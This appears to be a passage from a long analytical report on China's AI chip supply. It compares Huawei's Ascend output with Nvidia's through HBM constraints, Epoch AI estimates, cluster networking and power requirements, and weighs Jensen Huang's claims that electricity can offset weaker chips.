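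| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Mostly |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | Yes |
| Bonding the layers of HBM3 | Hanmi | Older, slower models |
| Joining dies or wafers copper to copper | EV Group, Besi | Yes |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | Yes |

SMIC's 7-nanometre production depends on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines such as ASML's NXT:1980, which Dutch and American rules allowed into China, including some SMIC plants. The NXT:1980 can print chips of that class if its owner accepts low output and poor yields.

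Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American restrictions six months late, or never, which has also helped China by giving its companies time to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, but Washington had still not done so by September 2025. Dylan Patel and colleagues thought the restricted HBM bonding machines were not that important, since older ones can do the same job more slowly at little extra cost.

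Part of China's difficulty with HBM is that it needs more time and experience. It has to convert DRAM lines, learn to bond the layers reliably and raise its yields. Export controls slow each of these steps but don't rule any of them out, and Chinese toolmakers are developing substitutes for foreign assembly equipment. Tom's Hardware expects China to produce HBM3 in volume in 2026 or 2027, but says stacking and packaging could limit supply even if CXMT makes enough suitable memory dies.

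Final assembly of the package looks like less of a problem, since Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. But their work will get harder. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. SMIC's transistors will barely shrink, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Each assembly failure will then waste more silicon and HBM.

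### Epoch AI's model

In September 2026 Epoch AI used these constraints to estimate how much computing power Huawei can produce. It assumed that HBM will be the scarcest part until at least 2028, so it calculated chip output from the supply of HBM.

Epoch AI's estimate starts with the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM, which SemiAnalysis put at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 and forecasts at 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others compete for it. It adds all the output of XMC, a manufacturer it assumes makes a tenth as much as CXMT. After allowing for failed stacks and packages, it divides the usable memory by the amount each Ascend chip needs, then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. It estimates Nvidia's production in a similar way from the company's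 share of the world's HBM, 52% in 2026 and 44% afterwards.

Two assumptions about timing together cut Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the forecast wafer levels only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

For 2026, Epoch AI also counts Huawei's other sources of memory. Its median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips, nearly twice the 800,000 of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship the same number. The last column below is calculated from the arithmetic speeds given earlier.

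| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, made to last by smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These come to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even on the estimates most favourable to Huawei. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as fast.

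Chinese HBM accounts for only about a seventh of Huawei's total. If Huawei had no other HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026. By 2028, CXMT's expansion would raise Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to just under 1 million H100-equivalents, but that would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output, which would be approaching 100 million.

Epoch AI also tested an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese manufacturers supply. Huawei would produce roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, about 11% of Nvidia's total. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI doesn't consider this case plausible.

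Even so much extra memory would leave a large gap because Huawei also gets less computing power out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI separates the two causes for the case in which Huawei has only Chinese HBM:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| The two multiplied together | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

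In 2026, the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia is mostly due to Huawei's limited supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2028 Huawei should have far more HBM, but Nvidia will have moved on to much faster chips, so memory supply and chip speed will contribute about equally to the gap. HBM would still limit how many chips Huawei could finish, but each extra chip would add less computing power relative to one of Nvidia's.

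Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which is the better guide to how fast a model generates answers. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output by this measure would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei does better here because its chips had slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's in 2026, although Nvidia's will have nearly three times as much as Huawei's by 2028.

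Some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. Epoch AI infers the quantity of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. For 2028, it has to guess the specifications of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Early reports put the chip's memory at a terabyte, while more recent ones put it as low as 192 gigabytes. Huawei could also make more chips from the same HBM by putting less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC. If logic dies or packaging ran short before HBM did, Huawei would produce less than estimated. Epoch AI says that even at the extremes of its ranges for 2026 to 2028, Nvidia would produce over 20 times as much as Huawei could with Chinese HBM.

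Downing's report suggests that the forecast for Chinese memory may be too high. If no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume by late November, it is hard to see where enough for 240,000 chips in 2026 would have come from, unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is one of them. Removing those chips would lower the 2026 total by only about 120,000 H100-equivalents. An overestimate would matter more for 2027 and 2028, when Huawei can no longer draw on the foreign stockpile.

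Huawei and Nvidia account for only part of the Chinese and American totals. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, the country as a whole would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia sells to the whole world, but American companies such as Google also have large numbers of chips they designed themselves. The estimates also leave out Nvidia chips that reach Chinese companies. Those chips are one reason China could have about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 while making so little of the hardware itself.

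### Earlier forecasts and what has changed

McGuire reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 using a different method. He multiplied public estimates of how many chips Huawei would make by the ch,ip performance in its published plans, without modelling the memory supply. He then repeated the calculation with twice as many chips to avoid underestimating Huawei.

| Huawei's AI chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
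|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| Dylan Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000, with Chinese HBM alone | – |
| McGuire's median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire's high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

In the high case, Huawei's computing power is 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it is under 3% in 2025 and 1% by 2027. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in the number of chips by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

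McGuire's high case for 2025 now looks about right, although he had described it as double the highest public estimates. Dylan Patel and colleagues had already called the figure of 200,000 badly wrong. This weakens arguments that rely on low counts of Huawei's chips, but it does little to support Huang's. McGuire's high case for 2026 has a third more chips than Epoch AI's estimate, yet both put Huawei's total computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. The difference between the two chip counts is small compared with the difference in performance between a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip.

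A year before Epoch AI, Dylan Patel and colleagues argued that memory was the bottleneck. They found that TSMC and SMIC could supply Huawei with dies for far more than 805,000 chips in 2025, but that there was not enough HBM for them. They expected CXMT to be able to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips with unlimited HBM. At 0.76 of an H100 each, even 5 million chips would equal only about 3.8 million H100s, a sixth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

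They also pointed to trade talks with Washington, in which Chinese negotiators asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Beijing would presumably have asked for those if it had thought logic dies were the problem.

Dylan Patel and colleagues wrongly predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed specifically for prefill, where slow memory matters less. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them. Patel and colleagues had considered chips with slower memory but judged them unsuitable for leading models. They also expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but the stockpile has lasted longer.

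The forecast for Chinese HBM has barely changed. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips for 2026 is slightly below the 2025 estimate, and each chip contains less memory than a 910C. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis. But reports of poor yields at CXMT, which came from different sources, also suggest that Chinese HBM output will be low.

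### Other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, one of Huawei's main Chinese competitors, seems to face the same shortage. Its revenue doubled from a year earlier to 3.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, but Popa says it missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

Cambricon's inventory of parts and products rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗* (可, 2026), a report on the company's meeting with investors. That is more than the company's sales in the first nine months of the year. A company with this much inventory that still can't ship enough chips may be waiting for one component, most likely HBM. Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, gave investors a more ordinary explanation, that the company buys according to orders and expected demand.

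Investors also asked about a rumour that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027. Chen replied that the company had never given out such a figure. At 100,000 yuan per chip, roughly the price of a 910C, its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would correspond to only 95,000 chips. But 郑 (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that Cambricon is targeting at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over the three years to 2028. It will need much more memory to meet that target.

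Smaller companies are expanding as well. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) puts the third-quarter revenue of Hygon, which also makes ordinary processors, at 5.9 billion yuan, up 45% from a year earlier. MetaX expected its revenue for the first nine months to have at least doubled, to between 2.5 and 3.1 billion yuan. Reuters reported that another designer, Iluvatar CoreX, would deliver 100,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, twice as many as it had planned in June. Some of the increase in revenue comes from higher prices, though, and these companies are competing with Huawei for HBM where their chips need it.

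### Huang's "millions" of chips

Huang's claim that China has "plenty of logic" is well supported. Dylan Patel and colleagues came to the same view, and Huawei needs only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. Huang was less convincing when he told Dwarkesh Patel that China's chip industry has "over-capacity". SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in the quarter when he spoke and 97.3% in the next, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a report on the company's results.

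Most of SMIC's capacity is no use for making AI processors. Its total is equivalent to about half a million 300-millimetre wafers a month, of which only around 60,000 would be at 7 nanometres or better. Even its business from the AI boom is largely in other products. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes the company's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, on unexpectedly strong demand for AI-related chips. His examples are BCD chips (a type used to manage power), specialty memory and controllers.

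Huang's claim about memory is harder to defend. China did have a large stock of older HBM, mainly HBM2E, an improved version of HBM2. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei began 2026 with only 2.8 million stacks and would use them up within the year. If China had plenty of HBM2, Huawei would have had little reason to design a chip around slower memory. Huang did have a point when he rejected Patel's suggestion that the most advanced HBM needs EUV machines. CXMT, which can't buy those machines, has since produced samples of HBM3E, though it has yet to show that it can make the memory cheaply or in large numbers.

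Huang gave no exact number or period for the "millions" of chips. Dylan Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or 1.3 million in total. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would bring the total since 2024 to 2.8 million by the end of the year, so "millions" would be a fair description by then, but it wasn't yet when Huang said it. He may have been counting dies. Most of the chips Huawei shipped in 2025 had two, which would give about 1.5 million dies for that year.

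If he was right and Huawei could ship 3 million chips in a single year, the same mix as in 2026 would provide the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s, under 8% of what Nvidia is producing. If each chip drew 1,000 watts, as Nvidia's B200 does, they would need about 7 gigawatts at the site, less than 0.2% of China's generating capacity.

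## Whether more electricity can make up for fewer or weaker chips

When Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Huawei's 910C does only a third to a half as much as an Nvidia H200, Huang replied that Chinese companies "use twice as many". Spare electricity can power the extra chips, but a factory still has to make their logic dies, and Huawei still has to obtain their memory.

Cheap power can compensate for chips that use more electricity to do the same computation, but not for a lack of chips. How much it helps China also depends on engineering, because weaker chips can substitute for stronger ones only if large numbers of them can work together.

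### What the extra power buys

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one machine. It competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The comparison below uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* and from SemiAnalysis, which gives a slightly higher ratio of Huawei's power use to Nvidia's, 4.1.

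| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations a second | 180,000 trillion | 300,000 trillion | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 14 TB | 49 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,230 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per trillion operations a second | 0.81 W | 1.87 W | 2.3 |

To do as much arithmetic as one NVL72, a Chinese company would need 60% of a CloudMatrix, or about 230 chips. They would draw 335 kilowatts, 190 more than Nvidia's rack. Over a year at full power, the extra electricity would come to 1.7 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $33,000 at Xie's price for Chinese solar power. The 230 chips would cost about $3.8 million at September's prices. Huang is right that a Chinese buyer has little reason to worry about efficiency, but that buyer needs about 230 chips to do the work an American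 buyer can do with 72.

Operators can use more electricity to speed up a chip directly by raising its voltage and running it faster, but the gain is limited. Power rises roughly with the cube of the speed, so running 10% faster takes about a third more power, and the chip soon gets too hot. Faster arithmetic also doesn't help when the chip is waiting for data from memory.

### How Huawei joins its chips

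Electricity helps more by powering a bigger network. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that copper cables are fast and reliable but can connect two cabinets at most. Nvidia avoids the problem by fitting its 72 chips into a single rack. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and 4 with switches, so Huawei has to send data between racks as light. This takes 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back.

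Nvidia announced a similar machine with 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production. SemiAnalysis says the transceivers and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Cheap electricity solves the power problem, but it doesn't make the machine cheaper to build or more reliable.

CloudMatrix's network is "non-blocking", meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending it to. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a 2025 paper by Zuo, Lin and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server. Each chip can send about 0.4 terabytes a second, compared with 0.9 for a Blackwell chip in its rack. A larger machine also leaves fewer chips idle between jobs. In the paper's simulation, a 384-chip machine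 kept over 94% of its chips assigned to work, while a 224-chip machine kept less than 91%.

TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these machines by September. A thousand of them would draw about 0.56 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is less than 0.05% of China's average electricity output.

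The next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 of the newer 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Huawei can't make the network non-blocking at that size. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group and eight groups in the whole machine. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data going to a distant cabinet has to share links with other traffic and may have to wait. Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other at once, which would show how serious the congestion is. Bandwidth also drops sharply for Nvidia's chips, from 0.9 terabytes a second inside the rack to 0.1 outside it. The SuperPoD that Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026).

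Xu said the full SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the rack Nvidia planned for 2026. The SuperPoD would use 114 times as many chips as that rack, which has 72, so Huawei would need about 17 chips to match one of Nvidia's. Huawei also plans to link 64 SuperPoDs into a cluster. That would take 524,288 950DT chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026.

### Which work suits many weak chips

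Huang asked why China couldn't put four or ten times as many chips together. It can, but a job doesn't always run four or ten times as fast. A simple model of one step of a job is

*time = calculation ÷ (number of chips × speed of each) + time spent exchanging data*

Suppose each step of a job takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of data exchange. With twice as many chips, the calculation takes 40 milliseconds and the whole step takes 60, so the job runs 1.7 times as fast. With ten times as many chips, the step takes 28 milliseconds, which is 3.6 times as fast, if the larger network is no slower. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by splitting the work into two batches, so that the chips calculate on one while exchanging data for the other.

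The model matters most when all the chips work on the same task. A company answering questions from a million users can give each group of chips its own copy of the AI model and its own users, so the groups hardly need to communicate. Twice as many chips then serve nearly twice as many people.

Huawei's machines are especially well suited to running mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few for each token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends each token to eight of them. Zuo and colleagues spread the experts across enough logic dies that each die held only one, which reduced how much each die had to read and calculate. The dies have to exchange data constantly, but the messages are small, so slower links do less harm.

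In Huawei's tests, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. This is good evidence that networking can make up for weaker arithmetic on suitable work. However, the comparison is between a manufacturer's controlled test and the average of a live service, and the H800 is an old chip. In the same tests, spreading the work over 256 dies instead of 8 reduced the rate at which each die sent tokens to the experts by about a quarter, from 71 to 54 gigabytes a second.

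Serving users who want fast answers reduces each chip's total output. Each Huawei chip produced 1,943 tokens a second when the time limit was 50 milliseconds per token, which might give a user only 20 tokens a second. When Huawei cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens a second. Nvidia's chips also lose output this way, but they are faster to begin with.

Training a leading model is probably the hardest case. It can involve tens of thousands of chips that repeatedly combine their results, and one failure can stop them all. 陶 notes that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, training stopped 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours. With twice as many chips, each failing at the same rate, it would stop about every hour and a half. If each stop wasted 15 minutes, the share of time lost would rise from 8% to 16%.

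Huawei acknowledges in a press release, carried in AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing*, that larger clusters often have lower utilisation and frequent interruptions to training. Xu claimed that redesigned components had made Huawei's optical links 100 times more reliable, and that the network could detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. A later machine, the 4,096-chip Atlas 960E, should also have fewer parts that can fail. It uses 5,500 optical units placed close to the processors instead of 48,000 separate modules, according to Lockwood, whose website collects the specifications of Ascend chips. Huawei has not yet published failure rates from customers' training runs that would confirm the improvement.

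Software can matter as much as the network. On one of Nvidia's newer racks, changing only the program that serves the model raised output per chip nearly fivefold, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI says that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. CANN may well improve as more Chinese developers use it, but more electricity won't speed that up.

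### Why networking doesn't solve the memory shortage

Huang suggested making up for China's slow memory by linking more chips together. This does pool the chips' bandwidth, but each extra chip needs eight more stacks of HBM. Huawei's CloudMatrix has 2.1 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's rack because it contains 3,072 stacks, compared with 576 in Nvidia's.

Using more chips therefore makes the HBM shortage worse. For the same amount of arithmetic, CloudMatrix needs more than twice as much HBM as the NVL72. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, the 910C had 128 gigabytes and the H800 had 80, so Huawei used 60% more memory per chip to produce about the same output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's remaining stockpile of foreign HBM and the memory smuggled in 2025 are enough for roughly 430,000 more 910Cs. Those chips would fill about 1,120 CloudMatrix machines, and more electricity would not raise that number.

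Networking does save some HBM. CloudMatrix lets its AI chips fetch data from the ordinary memory attached to its general-purpose processors, and this memory is easier to obtain than HBM. Zuo and colleagues used it to store the results of the model's work on earlier prompts. When the stored results covered half of a new prompt, the wait for the first word of the answer fell by 34%, and when they covered 90%, it fell by 59%. The model's parameters still have to stay in HBM, because the chips read them again for every token.

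### How much power a year's chips need

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. If each chip needs 1 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment at the site, together they would need 1.5 to 3 gigawatts. China's electricity output averaged about 1,210 gigawatts in 2025, so the chips would use 0.12% to 0.25% of it.

Published specifications suggest that the higher figure is more accurate. Lockwood lists a 950PR card at just under 600 watts. Huawei gives a maximum of 14.5 kilowatts for its Atlas 650E server, which holds eight 950DTs. That is 1.8 kilowatts per chip, not counting cluster switches and the building's cooling. The table adds an estimate of the power each published figure leaves out, based on Epoch AI's ratios for Nvidia systems, which may not fit Huawei's exactly.

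| Chip | Published power | Estimated power per chip at the site | Chips in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 600 W for the card | 1.5 kW | 750,000 | 1.1 GW |
| Ascend 910C | 559 kW for 384 chips and their network | 2.0 kW | 430,000 | 0.9 GW |
| Ascend 950DT | 14.5 kW for a server of eight | 2.9 kW | 320,000 | 0.9 GW |
| All | | 1.9 kW on average | 1.5 million | 2.9 GW |

These figures assume the chips run at full power, so actual use should be lower. But chips run for years, so the total grows as Huawei makes more. At 2 kilowatts each, the 2.8 million chips Huawei will have shipped from 2024 through 2026 would need about 5.6 gigawatts, still under 0.5% of China's average electricity output.

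Data centres' electricity use is a stricter comparison than national output, which includes power that isn't connected to data centres. Chinese data centres used an average of about 19 gigawatts in 2025, and Huawei's 2026 chips would add 15% to that. Supplying the extra power would take significant construction, but China has been adding over 500 gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

Suppose Chinese data centres could connect 12 gigawatts for these chips, or 1% of the country's average electricity output. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, starting from 2 kilowatts per chip.

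| | Chips | Power available | Power used | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 1.5 million | 12 GW | 3 GW | 880,000 |
| Twice the power | 1.5 million | 24 GW | 3 GW | 880,000 |
| Chips that waste twice as much power | 1.5 million | 12 GW | 6 GW | 880,000 |
| Twice the chips | 3 million | 12 GW | 6 GW | 1.76 million |

Doubling the number of chips doubles the computing power, but doubling the electricity adds none. The third row shows where Huang is right, since China could run much less efficient chips without losing any computing power. The 12 gigawatts would run out only if each chip needed more than 8 kilowatts, four times the assumed figure. If China used all its electricity for AI, it could run about 600 million of these chips, which Huawei would need 400 years to make at its 2026 rate.

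### Getting more out of the same chips

Huang's side has a better reply than the one about energy. Even if the supply of good chips and HBM is fixed, Chinese companies can get more useful work done by using slower memory, keeping old chips running and improving their algorithms.

Huawei already relies heavily on slower memory. The 950PR, which probably contains no true HBM, accounts for half the chips Huawei will make in 2026 and over 40% of their computing power. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it could write answers at only about 40% of the 950DT's speed. Huawei intends it for reading prompts and for recommendation systems in shopping and social media apps.

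How many chips with slow memory a company can use depends on what its customers ask for. In the DeepSeek-R1 tests, a 910C could read 6,688 tokens a second but write only 1,943. A request with 4,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer would take 0.60 seconds of one chip's time to read and 0.51 to write, so over half the work would suit a chip with slow memory. If the prompt had 1,000 tokens and the answer 4,000, as when a model reasons at length, reading would take only 7% of the time. The 950PR will therefore be most useful for tasks with long prompts and short answers, such as searching long documents or large amounts of code. Dividing the work this way does not depend on cheap electricity, so a country short of power could do it too. Epoch AI thinks some American labs may already be doing so with a similar Nvidia chip.

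Plentiful electricity makes it easier to keep old chips in service. Where power is scarce, owners have a reason to scrap an old chip, because a new one could make better use of the same electricity. A Chinese owner has enough power to run both. A chip that needs 2 kilowatts uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $350 at two cents per kilowatt-hour. It is worth keeping as long as it brings in more than the cost of its electricity and upkeep.

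Keeping old chips in use for longer adds little computing power while production grows quickly. If the number of chips made doubles every year, as Huawei's nearly did in 2026, those more than four years old make up only a sixteenth of all the chips ever made. Keeping them would add about 7% to the number in use, and less to computing power, since they are the weakest. If production stopped growing, using chips for eight years instead of four would double the number in use. Cheap electricity would then give China a real advantage, though the extra chips would all be old and the gain would end after eight years.

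Better algorithms could do far more. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It also compresses what it stores about a conversation, which cuts the memory needed for that by up to 93%. Zuo and colleagues ran the model with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of 16-bit ones, and found its accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests. But all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory even though most are idle at any moment, which is a problem for a country short of HBM. At 8 bits each, they fill 671 gigabytes, more than five 910Cs can hold.

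Huang spoke of tenfold gains from algorithms. If only Chinese developers made such a gain, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 8.8 million, which is 38% of Nvidia's expected 2026 production instead of 4%. But Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so American companies can adopt the same methods. Epoch AI also points out that advances that ease Huawei's memory shortage would ease Nvidia's. If both sides made the gain, Huawei's total would still be 4% of Nvidia's. A better algorithm saves electricity as well as computation, so it helps a country short of power at least as much as one short of chips.

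Better algorithms support Huang's argument more strongly if the question is what China can build, regardless of how much computing power the United States has. Patel was worried about a Chinese model that could find and exploit flaws in American software. A new training method might let China build such a model with a tenth of the chips, even if American companies used the method too. That supports Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power for models of this kind, but the method would save just as many chips if China's electricity were scarce.

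## What Chinese companies say and do

Analysts outside China can only estimate how many AI chips the country has. Chinese companies know how many they ordered, how many arrived and whether they have the electricity to run them. Their actions are therefore good evidence of whether chips or electricity is scarce. Their statements are weaker evidence, because executives can blame a shortage without spending any money to get around it.

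### What each view predicts

| | If chips are the limit | If electricity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finished data centres | Stand empty or hold unsuitable chips | Fill up as soon as they have power |
| AI chips | Sell at high prices and go straight into use | Wait in storage for a grid connection |
| Computing abroad | Companies rent it to get chips, even where power costs more | Companies rent it to get power |
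| Long-term plans | Shrink when chip supply falls | Shrink when grid connections run late |

In 2025, Microsoft had chips "sitting in inventory", which fits the right-hand column. Some behavior fits both columns. For example, Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, but a company short of power would also want them because they do more work per unit of electricity. Weak demand can also leave both chips and power idle, in which case neither is the limit.

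### What executives blame

The clearest statements came in November 2026, just after Washington announced that large overseas data centres would need a licence to rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected the rule to slow training of the company's next Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that cloud revenue might grow by only 30–45% the following year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter.

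Alibaba may also lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Wu blamed changes in the rules on computing power around the world. Even if all 20 gigawatts were in China, they would amount to about 0.5% of the country's generating capacity. Alibaba is considering using less electricity because it expects to have fewer chips, which is hard to explain if it lacks electricity. Some of those data centres would have been abroad, though, where the new rule applies directly.

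Tencent and Alibaba still have money to spend. Tencent's capital spending rose 527% from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter. CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026) reports that Tencent's advance payments had been unusually high and that it had now signed all the long-term contracts it wanted. Buyers often pay in advance when they fear shortages. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier, and said more expensive chip components were one reason.

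Both companies distinguished between training models and running them. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company's cloud business mainly runs models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. The shortage they described was therefore mostly of chips for training.

Other Chinese developers have fewer alternatives. Zhipu has publicly asked for help getting computing power, according to the University of Washington. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and has turned to Huawei, which has chips but no leading AI lab to demonstrate them. But private companies' complaints may exaggerate the national shortage. According to the University of Washington, a state allocation system takes most of the AI chips China makes and favours state-backed labs. Still, the state would have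 little reason to allocate chips if there were enough for everyone.

Executives talk about electricity mainly as a cost. Baidu's finance chief, Henry He, told investors in March that power can make up about 35% of the cost of running models, Gordon (2026) reports in *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*. He put the price at as little as five US cents per kilowatt-hour in western provinces such as Ningxia, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. The price difference is a good reason to build in the west, but it doesn't mean that companies are waiting for power.

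All these executives have a stake in what they say. Blaming Washington is easier than admitting to a slow product, and Alibaba benefits from praising its own chips because it plans to list its chip division, T-Head, in Hong Kong. The forecast of slower growth is more convincing because it was unwelcome news for Alibaba's shareholders.

### Rationing

In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after demand surged for its new model, Kimi K3. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Moonshot said it was adding capacity as fast as it could and would reopen subscriptions in batches. The same month, DeepSeek was due to start charging developers double at peak hours, according to *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

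A company might turn customers away because of a sudden rush of users or a shortage of power, rather than a shortage of chips. Moonshot did say its chips were the problem. For DeepSeek, the money involved is better evidence of what is scarce.

DeepSeek published figures for two hours of its service on 1 December. Each Ascend 950 card brought in about 118 yuan an hour, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026). A 950DT needs roughly 2.9 kilowatts at the site. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a cover story by Zhao, Fan and Han for the business magazine Caixin, reports that the solar and wind project in Zhongwei will supply data centres at 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the card's electricity would cost about 1 yuan an hour. Even at He's figure for Beijing, it would cost only about 5 yuan.

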